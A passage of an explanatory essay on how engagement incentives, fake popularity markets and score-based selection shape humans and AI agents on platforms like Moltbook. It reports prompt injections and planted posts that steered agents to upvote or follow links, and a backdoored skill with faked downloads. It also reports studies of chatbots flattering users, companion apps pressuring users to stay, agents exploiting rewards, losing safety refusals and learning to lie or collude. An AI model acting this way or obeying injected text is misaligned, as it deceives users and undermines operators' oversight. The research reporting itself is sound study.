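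Several large experiments found that ranking had little effect on what people believe. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues report that this had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. In another experiment, cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), Nyhan and colleagues showed participants less content from like-minded sources and found no measurable change in the participants' attitudes.

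*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports that Facebook's algorithm showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more from like-minded ones. Part of the reason may be that Facebook had already changed how it treated civic and health posts that spring, so it was no longer ranking purely for engagement.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X in which users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved toward more conservative opinions. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

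These findings are good evidence against the claim that a few weeks or months of engagement ranking makes individual readers much more hostile. They provide less evidence about creators, because when an experiment changes the feeds of some readers, publishers and parties still write for everyone else and their incentives barely change. If a small share of its audience had been given a different feed, the Polish party would have had little reason to return to its earlier tone.

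*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for creators more directly, by giving Reddit users a public badge that cost $1. A private message from an apparent human or an obvious bot praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the award came from a lottery. The study included 2,442 cases across these eight conditions and a control group that received no award.

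None of the awards led recipients to post more over the next 12 hours. Praise for logic, empathy or morality also didn't lead recipients to use more language of that kind, though only 545 cases had enough text for this test. Recipients of lottery awards from the bot then made fewer and shorter contributions than the control group. Posts by people whom the "human" account had praised for their morality received more votes, but this result disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons.

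Oda and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects. An earlier Reddit experiment with anonymous awards and larger groups did find that awards increased effort. The null result is also compatible with the outrage study. If twice the usual feedback changes behaviour by only 2–3%, a single badge could easily have an effect too small to detect. Repeated feedback may matter more than an occasional prize, and people don't respond to every reward a platform offers.

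### From people to agents

The same incentive applies to agents whenever a platform gives visibility to posts that get reactions. Agents also make it easier to find out what works. An operator can generate a hundred persona files in an afternoon and compare their scores, whereas a party's media team has to write each new kind of post. An agent that checks Moltbook every 30 minutes can read the reactions to its posts 48 times a day. The operator can then replace every weak performer with copies of the best one in a single round, while a person's outrage may rise by a few percent after a day when their posts do well.

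Some human limits don't apply to AI agents. People get tired, and their habits can make them slow to respond to new rewards. They may also be ashamed of what works, as the Spanish parties' remarks suggest. An agent can post the same attack all night, and its operator can erase its history by restoring an older folder. An agent's instructions and its underlying model's training may still prevent some attacks, but an operator can change the instructions or switch models.

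The human evidence could also overstate the effect on agents. Likes influence how soon people post again, but an agent on a schedule can keep posting whether or not anyone reacts. People tend to notice their likes without being told to look, while an agent may never retrieve its karma.

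## What did bot farms and fake reviews show?

Publishers and political parties on Facebook had to post something that drew reactions, but anyone with a little money can buy them. Bot farms, businesses that run large numbers of fake accounts, sell views, likes, followers and comments, while other sellers recruit real people to leave paid reviews. Researchers have measured several of these markets, so we know roughly what a fake reputation costs and who finds it worth buying.

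### Where fake accounts come from

Most platforms text new users a code to check that a person is signing up, so a fake account usually starts with a phone number. Vendors keep banks of thousands of SIM cards and sell the codes that arrive on them. One card can serve hundreds of platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the first systematic study of this trade, introduced an index of daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

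The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* summarises the results for the year to July 2025. Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese phone number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one. The researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. An account cost about $0.10 on X or Instagram, $0.12 on Amazon and $1.02 on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

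These prices understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the average American price, a buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would spend about $1.24 per working account with the first vendor and at most $0.29 with the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block, whereas numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. Detection therefore made working accounts more expensive, but vendors kept selling them.

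### Paid reviews on Amazon

Amazon's filters are more likely to catch reviews by bots, so many sellers pay real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit these customers. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. The customer buys the product, gives it five stars and gets the money back through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

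The researchers followed roughly 1,500 of these products. After a campaign began, new reviews per week nearly doubled and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, which may explain some of this increase.

In March 2020, Amazon happened to delete an unusually large number of reviews just as the sellers of 74 products were starting fake-review campaigns, so these products gained few reviews. Their sales ranks worsened by about 45% compared with products whose campaigns had gone ahead. Price cuts and advertising didn't explain the gap, which is good evidence that the fake reviews themselves increased sales.

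Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, and half the campaigns lasted six days or less. Most sellers had already made their extra sales by the time the reviews disappeared.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers share code in projects called repositories. Users can give a repository a star, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Startups buy stars to impress investors, job seekers buy them to improve their profiles, and criminals buy them to make malware look trustworthy.

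He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched five and a half years of public records for accounts that starred a single repository and then went inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time. They found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a fake-star campaign. In July 2024, such repositories made up 16.7% of those that gained at least 50 stars. Seven sellers that the researchers found through Google charged $0.10 to $1.62 per star.

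The method identifies suspicious behaviour, so it probably flags some innocent projects. However, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. The flagged repositories' names suggest that most offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots as bait for malware.

Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% more for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative. Fake stars may not be the cause, since a maintainer who buys stars may also neglect the project.

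### When faking pays

Faking a reputation pays as long as

V > N × c + p × L.

Here, V is the value of the added reputation, N is the number of fake accounts needed, c is the cost per account, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is the loss if that happens.

Sherry He and colleagues calculated the direct cost of a fake review on Amazon. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller gives away one unit and pays sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's 8% commission, for a total of about $19.37. Each additional genuine sale earns $8 after the commission, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.37 and each sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales to break even.

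This calculation leaves out punishment. If each fake review also carried a 1% chance of losing a listing worth $5,000, the expected loss would be $50, and the seller of the cheaper product would need 8.7 extra sales instead of 2.4.

Buying 500 GitHub stars at 12 cents each costs $60. If a startup has a 5% chance of getting caught and would lose $20,000 in business as a result, its expected loss is $1,000, so it should buy the stars only if they are worth more than $1,060. A criminal with a disposable repository has almost nothing to lose and needs to make only a little over $60. The threat of detection may therefore deter the startup but not the criminal. This fits the finding that 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

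### What agents change

An account's price matters less if its behaviour reveals that it is fake. In fake-star campaigns on GitHub, 78% of the accounts did almost nothing except give stars. About 15% had a more realistic mix of activity, such as creating repositories and adding code. Building such a history used to take either human work or fairly elaborate software, but an AI agent can post, reply and write code by itself. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

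Using agents saves less money when each fake action requires a real purchase. A language model can write an Amazon review for very little, but sales tax and Amazon's commission still come to about $3.64 on a $25 order, which is 36 times the average price of verifying an X account.

On a site for agents, automated behaviour is also a poor sign of fraud. Thousands of honest Moltbook agents may run every half hour, read the same popular posts and upvote them. A detector that looks for accounts acting together could easily mistake them for a bot farm, or miss a bot farm hidden among them.

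Moltbook also shows how hard it is to tell how many people are behind a crowd of agents. In early February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million access keys for agents but only 17,000 humans, or about 88 agents per person. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

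The average of 88 agents per person doesn't show that a typical owner had many agents. It would be the same if 16,999 people had one agent each and a single person had registered the other 1.48 million. That example is extreme, but Nagli told CTech that anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop command. Agents could also register before any human had verified them, so a study that counted only agents linked to a verified X account would leave out the unclaimed ones and might find that nearly every owner had just one. Both counts could be correct because they cover different groups of agents.

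Most registered agents never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted by 9 March, equal to about 8% of the 1.5 million registered in early February. But silent accounts can still supply votes or followers if the platform lets them vote or follow.

Even verified agents could be cheap. If an operator needed a separate X account for each one, 1,000 agents would cost about $100 at the average verification price, plus email addresses and failed attempts. The operator could reuse them, so if all 1,000 voted on 100 posts, each vote would cost about a tenth of a cent.

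Someone who wants votes may be able to use other people's agents instead of creating accounts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes an assessment that found 506 prompt injections during the site's first 72 hours. A prompt injection is text that tricks a language model into treating someone else's content as instructions. Some of the injections could make agents upvote posts or follow accounts, which would turn honest operators' agents into a free bot farm. Researchers traced most of the attempts they observed to one malicious actor. The number of attempts doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions.

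### An inflated skill on ClawHub

Fake popularity can also spread software from one agent to another. ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are add-on packages for OpenClaw. According to the blog ClawSouls, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a hidden backdoor and used bots to raise its download count above 4,000. It became the most downloaded skill on the site, and developers in seven countries ran it.

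O'Reilly did this as a demonstration. The skill's description warns that download counts "can be trivially inflated" and tells users to read a skill's source code. ClawKit, a separate directory, reproduces that description on its *What Would Elon Do?* page but lists the skill under the words "Official Verified".

The experiment shows that someone could buy or fake a top rank on ClawHub, but not how many of the developers chose the skill because of its rank. It also shows how a false score could affect agents whose operators never tried to cheat. If an operator chooses skills by download count, a malicious skill at the top of the list could end up in every agent they run.

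### Who gains when scores are for sale

Some economists have argued that fake reviews can be harmless or even useful. A good new product may struggle to get its first reviews, and its seller may be willing to pay more for fake ones than the seller of a worse product would, because satisfied customers will come back. If better sellers buy more fake reviews, the inflated ratings can still point customers toward better products, much as advertising might. In the earlier model of a score made of quality and manipulation, the two would then be positively correlated.

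The Amazon data mostly point the other way. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose. Part of the rise is automatic, because genuine bad reviews make up a larger share once the fake five-star reviews stop. But average ratings also fell below their level at the start of the campaigns. The rise in one-star reviews was especially large for products listed for less than 60 days, the opposite of what we would expect if good new products were buying reviews to get started.

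The break-even calculation suggests one reason. If a seller makes a worse product for less money but charges the same price, each fake review costs less and each extra sale earns more. A seller whose product costs $15 to make needs fewer than a third as many extra sales to break even as one whose product costs $20. Cheap production doesn't always mean poor quality, but when it does, the sellers with the worst products have the most to gain from fake reviews.

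Fake reviews can hurt honest sellers even if they never encounter a fake reviewer. Products with fake reviews moved up in Amazon's search results, which pushed other products down. They largely kept their better positions for two months after the campaigns, even as their sales fell. The study didn't measure how much competitors lost.

The same could happen to agents. Suppose honest agents earn between 0 and 100 upvotes per post, and another agent's operator spends $20 on 200 upvotes at 10 cents each. That agent outranks all the honest ones, whatever the quality of its posts. Other operators who copy its persona or skills would be copying something that had little to do with its success. An agent with a wallet and instructions to increase its karma might even buy votes itself. An operator who looks only at the final score would keep that agent and drop the honest ones.

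GitHub shows that a platform can limit this advantage. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared in an archive of its Trending page for five programming languages. Hao He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's algorithm filters out most superficially popular projects. Fake stars still raised the star count on a repository's own page, where visitors couldn't easily tell them from real ones.

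## What do human and AI audiences reward?

Bought votes raise a score whatever the audience thinks. An agent that doesn't buy votes needs real reactions, so selection will favour its manipulation only if the audience responds better to manipulation than to honest content. The audience may be people, other agents, or a language model that an operator uses as a judge.

### Flattering advice

The evidence on human audiences is strongest for flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute and that other users had blamed them for it. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict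 from their own lives with a flattering or a disapproving version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to use the same AI for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The flattered group felt 25% more in the right and was 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

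In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply about a dispute came from a person and told others that it came from an AI. Those who thought it came from a person trusted it more, but flattery changed both groups' views of the dispute about equally. Labelling an agent as an AI may therefore make people more sceptical of it without protecting them from its flattery.

The comparison between flattering and disapproving chatbots probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being condemned. The experiments had no neutral condition, and a balanced reply might have done nearly as well as a flattering one. They also measured what people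 said they would do, so we don't know how many would have come back.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it. The audit doesn't show whether the companies asked for these replies or the chatbots produced them on their own.

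The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one exchange with a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (out of 100) |
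|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer, but not because they enjoyed it. In a sample of participants who replied to a manipulative message, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and some to complain. A complaint such as "Are you threatening me?" still adds a message to the engagement count.

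An operator who selects for time spent would keep all five tactics. One who selects for low cancellations would probably drop the grabbing, the neediness and the demand for an answer. Either operator would keep the hint that there is one more thing to say, because it produced the most engagement and no measurable increase in the wish to quit. Participants rated this hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so people can evidently notice manipulation and still not punish it.

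The results in the last column warrant caution. The neutral farewell in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some readers off and made the hint look better by comparison. The researchers also did not track real cancellations. The engagement result is firmer, because De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people and found a similar effect after chats of five and 15 minutes.

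### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

Ratings from ordinary use suggest that people may also reward an AI that does too much of their thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which Claude made moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. For example, Claude might agree that strangers were conspiring against a user, or write every message the user sent to a partner.

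Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or taken on value judgements that weren't theirs. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. For example, someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote, "it wasn't me".

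This suggests that users punish harm once they notice it. But a score collected right after a conversation will miss harm that users notice later or never notice. A person who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it, and a person who regrets a message a week later is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

The data can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Most users never rate a conversation, each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a different answer. Many of these users also asked Claude to decide for them, so Claude was often doing what they asked rather than manipulating them. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

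### What makes AI agents follow a link

In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, security researchers at Zenity Labs tried to mislead agents running on GPT-5.2 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. They saved a copy of Moltbook's feed, replaced one post with their own, and checked whether the agents ignored it, upvoted it, commented on it or followed its link.

The agents largely ignored crude prompt injections. They skipped posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement, and sometimes downvoted them. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. Posts did well when they told a story, such as a supposed audit of a network of agents, ended with an open question, or discussed skills and heartbeats. Zenity Labs suggests that these topics worked because the same terms appear in the agents' instructions. It doesn't report how many agents or posts it tested,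 so we can't tell how large these differences were.

The researchers then used the successful formats on Moltbook, in posts about a project to connect agents. In less than a week, visitors from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries followed the planted link, though another page by Zenity puts the figure at over 900. Some agents also published their own versions of the posts, which spread the content without further work from the researchers.

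The posts hid their real purpose, so the campaign shows that deception can work on agents at a considerable scale. It is weaker evidence about which style works best, because the live site had no comparison group of plain posts. The researchers' own accounts also upvoted the posts to make them look credible, casting 14 of the 35 upvotes on one example. Internet addresses also don't correspond one-to-one with agents, since several agents can share an address and one agent can use several.

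### The post that announced its own karma farming

Agents on Moltbook apparently rewarded manipulation in an early 2026 post by an account called SelfOrigin. The account predicted that the post would get many upvotes and reach first place, and apologised for tricking the agents that voted for it. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments. They think agents favour confident, direct claims and therefore made the prediction come true, but they didn't test this.

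If the votes were real, thousands of agents rewarded a trick that the post had openly explained to them. However, the highest count in the later dataset by Zerhoudi and colleagues is only 7,858. The post may be missing from that dataset, or the site may have corrected its total. Spinner and Illingworth also mention posts about a race condition in the voting system. An agent that sends many votes at the same moment may have them all counted before the site registers that it has already voted. Other early totals look just as doubtful, such as the more than 65,000 upvotes that the *Moltbook Risk Assessment* reports for manifestos against humanity.

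Even a genuine upvote may not mean that an agent was persuaded. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave its agents a checklist: pick three interesting posts from the newest 25, upvote everything they found interesting, and follow any agent they had upvoted several times. Spinner's bot summarised the main themes on Moltbook and upvoted every post it cited, so a scam post could earn karma by being cited as an example of a scam.

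Popularity also seems to attract votes. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) analysed 357 Moltbook posts and found that posts which had already received attention tended to get more upvotes. After accounting for this, only philosophical questions stood out, with about 1.58 times as many upvotes. Early fake votes might therefore bring in real ones, although fake stars on GitHub did little to attract genuine users.

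### Language models as judges

An operator with hundreds of variants can't read everything they write, and may let a language model choose the best output. The choice then depends on that model's biases.

AI models may favour whoever tells the story. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes that Reddit users had judged to be the author's fault. On average, the models cleared the author in 51% of cases. Random guessing would have cleared about half, and the test included no posts whose authors were not at fault, so we can't tell from this result whether the models favoured the authors or just judged poorly. But across all the study's datasets, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, which makes favouritism more likely. An agent that submits a flattering account of its own work might benefit from the same tendency.

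AI judges can also miss subtle flattery. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label how other models responded to users. Measured against human annotators' labels, it reliably separated open approval from open disapproval but struggled to separate implied approval from neutrality. A judge like this could catch "you did nothing wrong" and overlook a reply that accepts the user's version of events without saying so.

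A judge may also have no clear preference either way. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model. Developers train such models to predict which answers people prefer, then use them to score another model's answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that weakened users' judgement. In terms of Price's equation, the slope for this trait was close to zero.

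That is better than the users' own ratings would suggest, but it also means the judge did little to filter out harmful answers. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. An operator who instead asks a model which post is more engaging might get a less neutral judge.

### When disapproval doesn't lower the score

An audience can dislike spam without stopping it. Zenity Labs found Moltbook's largest community so full of cryptocurrency spam that an ordinary post dropped out of the 15 newest within a minute. Agents that skip spam leave the spammer's karma unchanged. Only downvotes reduce it, and posts in the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues received fewer than one downvote for every 100 upvotes. If a spammer leaves 400 comments and 2% of them get one upvote each, the spammer gains 8 karma, more than a careful post with five upvotes would earn.

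In a February 2026 experiment, the AI safety project Failure-First published nine posts on Moltbook about its research. They received no upvotes and 20 comments, 18 of them spam. The spam accounts had between 522 and 2,234 karma, while the agent that wrote the most thoughtful reply had 67. One spam account posted only generic praise, such as "Solid analysis". The sample is tiny, and we don't know how these accounts earned their karma.

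The evidence supports the premise that human audiences reward flattery and curiosity hooks. Guilt and coercion earn rewards if the score counts minutes, but probably not if it counts people who leave. AI agents respond to a good story with a hidden purpose. They resist crude commands and obvious spam, but so weakly that spam still earns a net reward. These studies did not test whether agents reward flattery aimed at them, or how either audience responds to a serious threat or a scam that costs it money.

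## How do operators select agents without training them, and what do they get?

When an audience likes flattery or a good story, operators can get agents that flatter or tell good stories without training them, by keeping and copying the variants that score best.

### One round, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to promote a plant-care app on a site for agents. The operator sets up five variants of an agent, each with its own account, that differ in their prompts, persona files, models, tools and posting schedules. After a week, the operator checks each variant's karma and followers and how many people installed the app, then deletes the three weakest and copies the other two. Each copy gets a small change, such as a bolder persona or a cheaper model, before the next week begins.

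The winning agent might run on a newer model, post at night and begin every post with "What plant shops won't tell you". The operator may think the schedule made it win, but they copy the whole folder, including the opening line and any notes the agent saved in MEMORY.md. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it is inherited along with another trait that selection favours. An operator can find out what worked by changing one thing at a time, but that takes more rounds.

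Many operators seem to intervene by hand. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined the timing of posts by 9,838 Moltbook agents that had posted at least five times. An agent that only follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. Just 15.3% did, while 54.8% posted so irregularly that Li attributes the pattern to human prompting. Irregular timing can have other causes, such as a laptop going to sleep. But after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents themselves, irregular posters returned first, which supports Li's interpretation. The timing data don't show how many of these owners also compared scores.

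### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies have run a similar process on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that process images.

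To find out how much this could help, the researchers submitted their own variants. They first entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

The identical copies' scores differed only by luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is probably real, since it is about 2.2 times its standard error. A company that keeps the best of many variants therefore gets one whose high score reflects both luck and real appeal to voters.

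The study also includes simulations, but it describes them inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20, so the live experiment is better evidence. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They had no access to the final scores of Meta's private variants, and the study can't show whether selection favoured flattery, better answers or both.

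### Choosing each reply by predicted engagement

An operator can also select among an agent's replies without changing the agent's weights. Chai, a companion app with millions of users, tested this on its chatbots, which play friends, mentors or fictional characters (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). For each message from a user, the chatbot's language model wrote four possible replies. A smaller model, which Chai had trained on records of past conversations, estimated how engaging each reply would be, and the app showed the user only the highest-rated one.

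The researchers built three versions of the scoring model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose replies were not selected.

| Scoring model's prediction | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
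|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The active-user percentages have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking of the lower two rows is uncertain. But the version that produced the longest conversations kept the fewest users. This fits the finding that guilt and coercion can keep people in a chat while making them want to quit the app.

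Irvine and colleagues did not examine whether the selected replies were more manipulative. The audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye included Chai, but it does not show this either, because it took place years later and did not compare selected replies with unselected ones. The Chai paper is also an unfinished report by the company itself, with an X in place of a few numbers. However, its main tests had at least 10,000 new users in each group.

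Selecting from 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, but writing the replies took four times as much computation. Slower replies also reduced engagement, with an artificial delay of one second shortening conversations by 3%. Chai kept the number of candidates at four for most of its tests.

### Searches that run by themselves

Nobody at Chai had to read the replies, and software can also automate the rest of the selection process. In automatic prompt search, a program changes an agent's instructions, tests each version and keeps the ones that score best. Another language model often does the scoring.

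Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a working system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. A language model judged whether the explanations were sound. After one change to the prompt, the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision (the share of reported defects that were real) stayed the same. The new prompt had only taught the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. In another incident, faulty labels in the test data led the search to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. Wahi reports a single case of his own, so we don't know how common such failures are.

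A search can also damage a behaviour that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a program called AFlow to improve an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to answer a request. AFlow tried changes for 20 rounds and kept what worked best on ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% afterwards, although the model was the same.

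The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers to each request and then combined or chose among them, tending to prefer the most detailed. More detail is often better for ordinary programming problems, but when the request is for malware, the most detailed answer may be the one that works. After the researchers added a safety instruction to the selection step, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

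### Agents that rewrite themselves

If an agent reads its own results and adjusts, the operator doesn't need to be involved at all. According to Wahi, two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to exploit a reward through feedback in its context, without any change to its weights. Later experiments have tested how learning this way affects agents' honesty and safety.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that saved its past conversations and customer ratings, and retrieved some of these memories for each new request. Its behaviour remained stable until about round 60 of 100, when it suddenly began to make many more unsafe decisions. The logs recorded that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From this it had apparently learned that refunds lead to good ratings. A single reward was enough because the agent could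 retrieve that memory repeatedly.

The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with an invented history of actions and ratings. In one, an agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models tested made no unsafe choices without the histories, but with them they chose unsafely 71.8% of the time on average. Telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to make the bad choice tempting, so these rates show that past ratings can mislead an agent, but not how often they would in practice.

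An agent's past rewards can even lead it to earn less. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave language models maths problems that they could solve with or without a coding tool. The models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering without it, and gained 1.2 points for a correct answer to an easy problem and 5 for a hard one. The researchers trained one model to use the tool, then let it build up a record of easy problems, for which using the tool usually lowered the score.

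Over five rounds, this model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. It gained about 0.2 points per hard problem by skipping the tool but lost 0.7 through the extra mistakes. A version of the model without the tool-use training used the tool less in the first round (45.2%) but more in the last (24.8%). The experiment did not involve manipulation, but it is relevant because a few rounds of experience in the context undid a behaviour that a developer had deliberately trained.

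### Does competition teach agents to lie?

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether agents that rewrite their own instructions become manipulative. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. Each agent has a private profile that lists its real abilities, costs and limits. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the agents claim and picks a winner. An auditor, also played by GPT-4o, compares the claims with the profiles and counts the false ones. After the bidding, the agent reads the transcript, works out what it could do better and rewrites its instructions.

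The table shows averages across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contained deception | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Deception increased in all six models, but by far less than the number of contracts they won. The agents were already lying in nearly nine out of ten sessions and losing almost every time, so more frequent lying is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The agents may have learned to tell more convincing lies, or to address what the client had asked for.

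Agents could also win when the researchers told them to look for truthful strategies while rewriting their own instructions. Gemini won every bid this way. But agents that looked for deceptive strategies did better in new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its bids after learning to deceive, compared with 67% after learning to be honest. Agents told to look for truthful strategies also still lied. Gemini and Kimi lied in fewer turns than agents without such guidance, but they made more false claims per session (more than five, compared with about 3.7).

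Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once most of a population uses it, rivals using another strategy can't displace it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once. Clients also had no way to check a claim, and no supplier had to deliver the work. A real client who discovered a lie might leave a bad review or refuse to pay. The results do show that a single rewrite can make an already deceptive agent more successful without making it more honest.

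### Habits that spread from agent to agent

An agent can also learn from other agents' results. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and earned.

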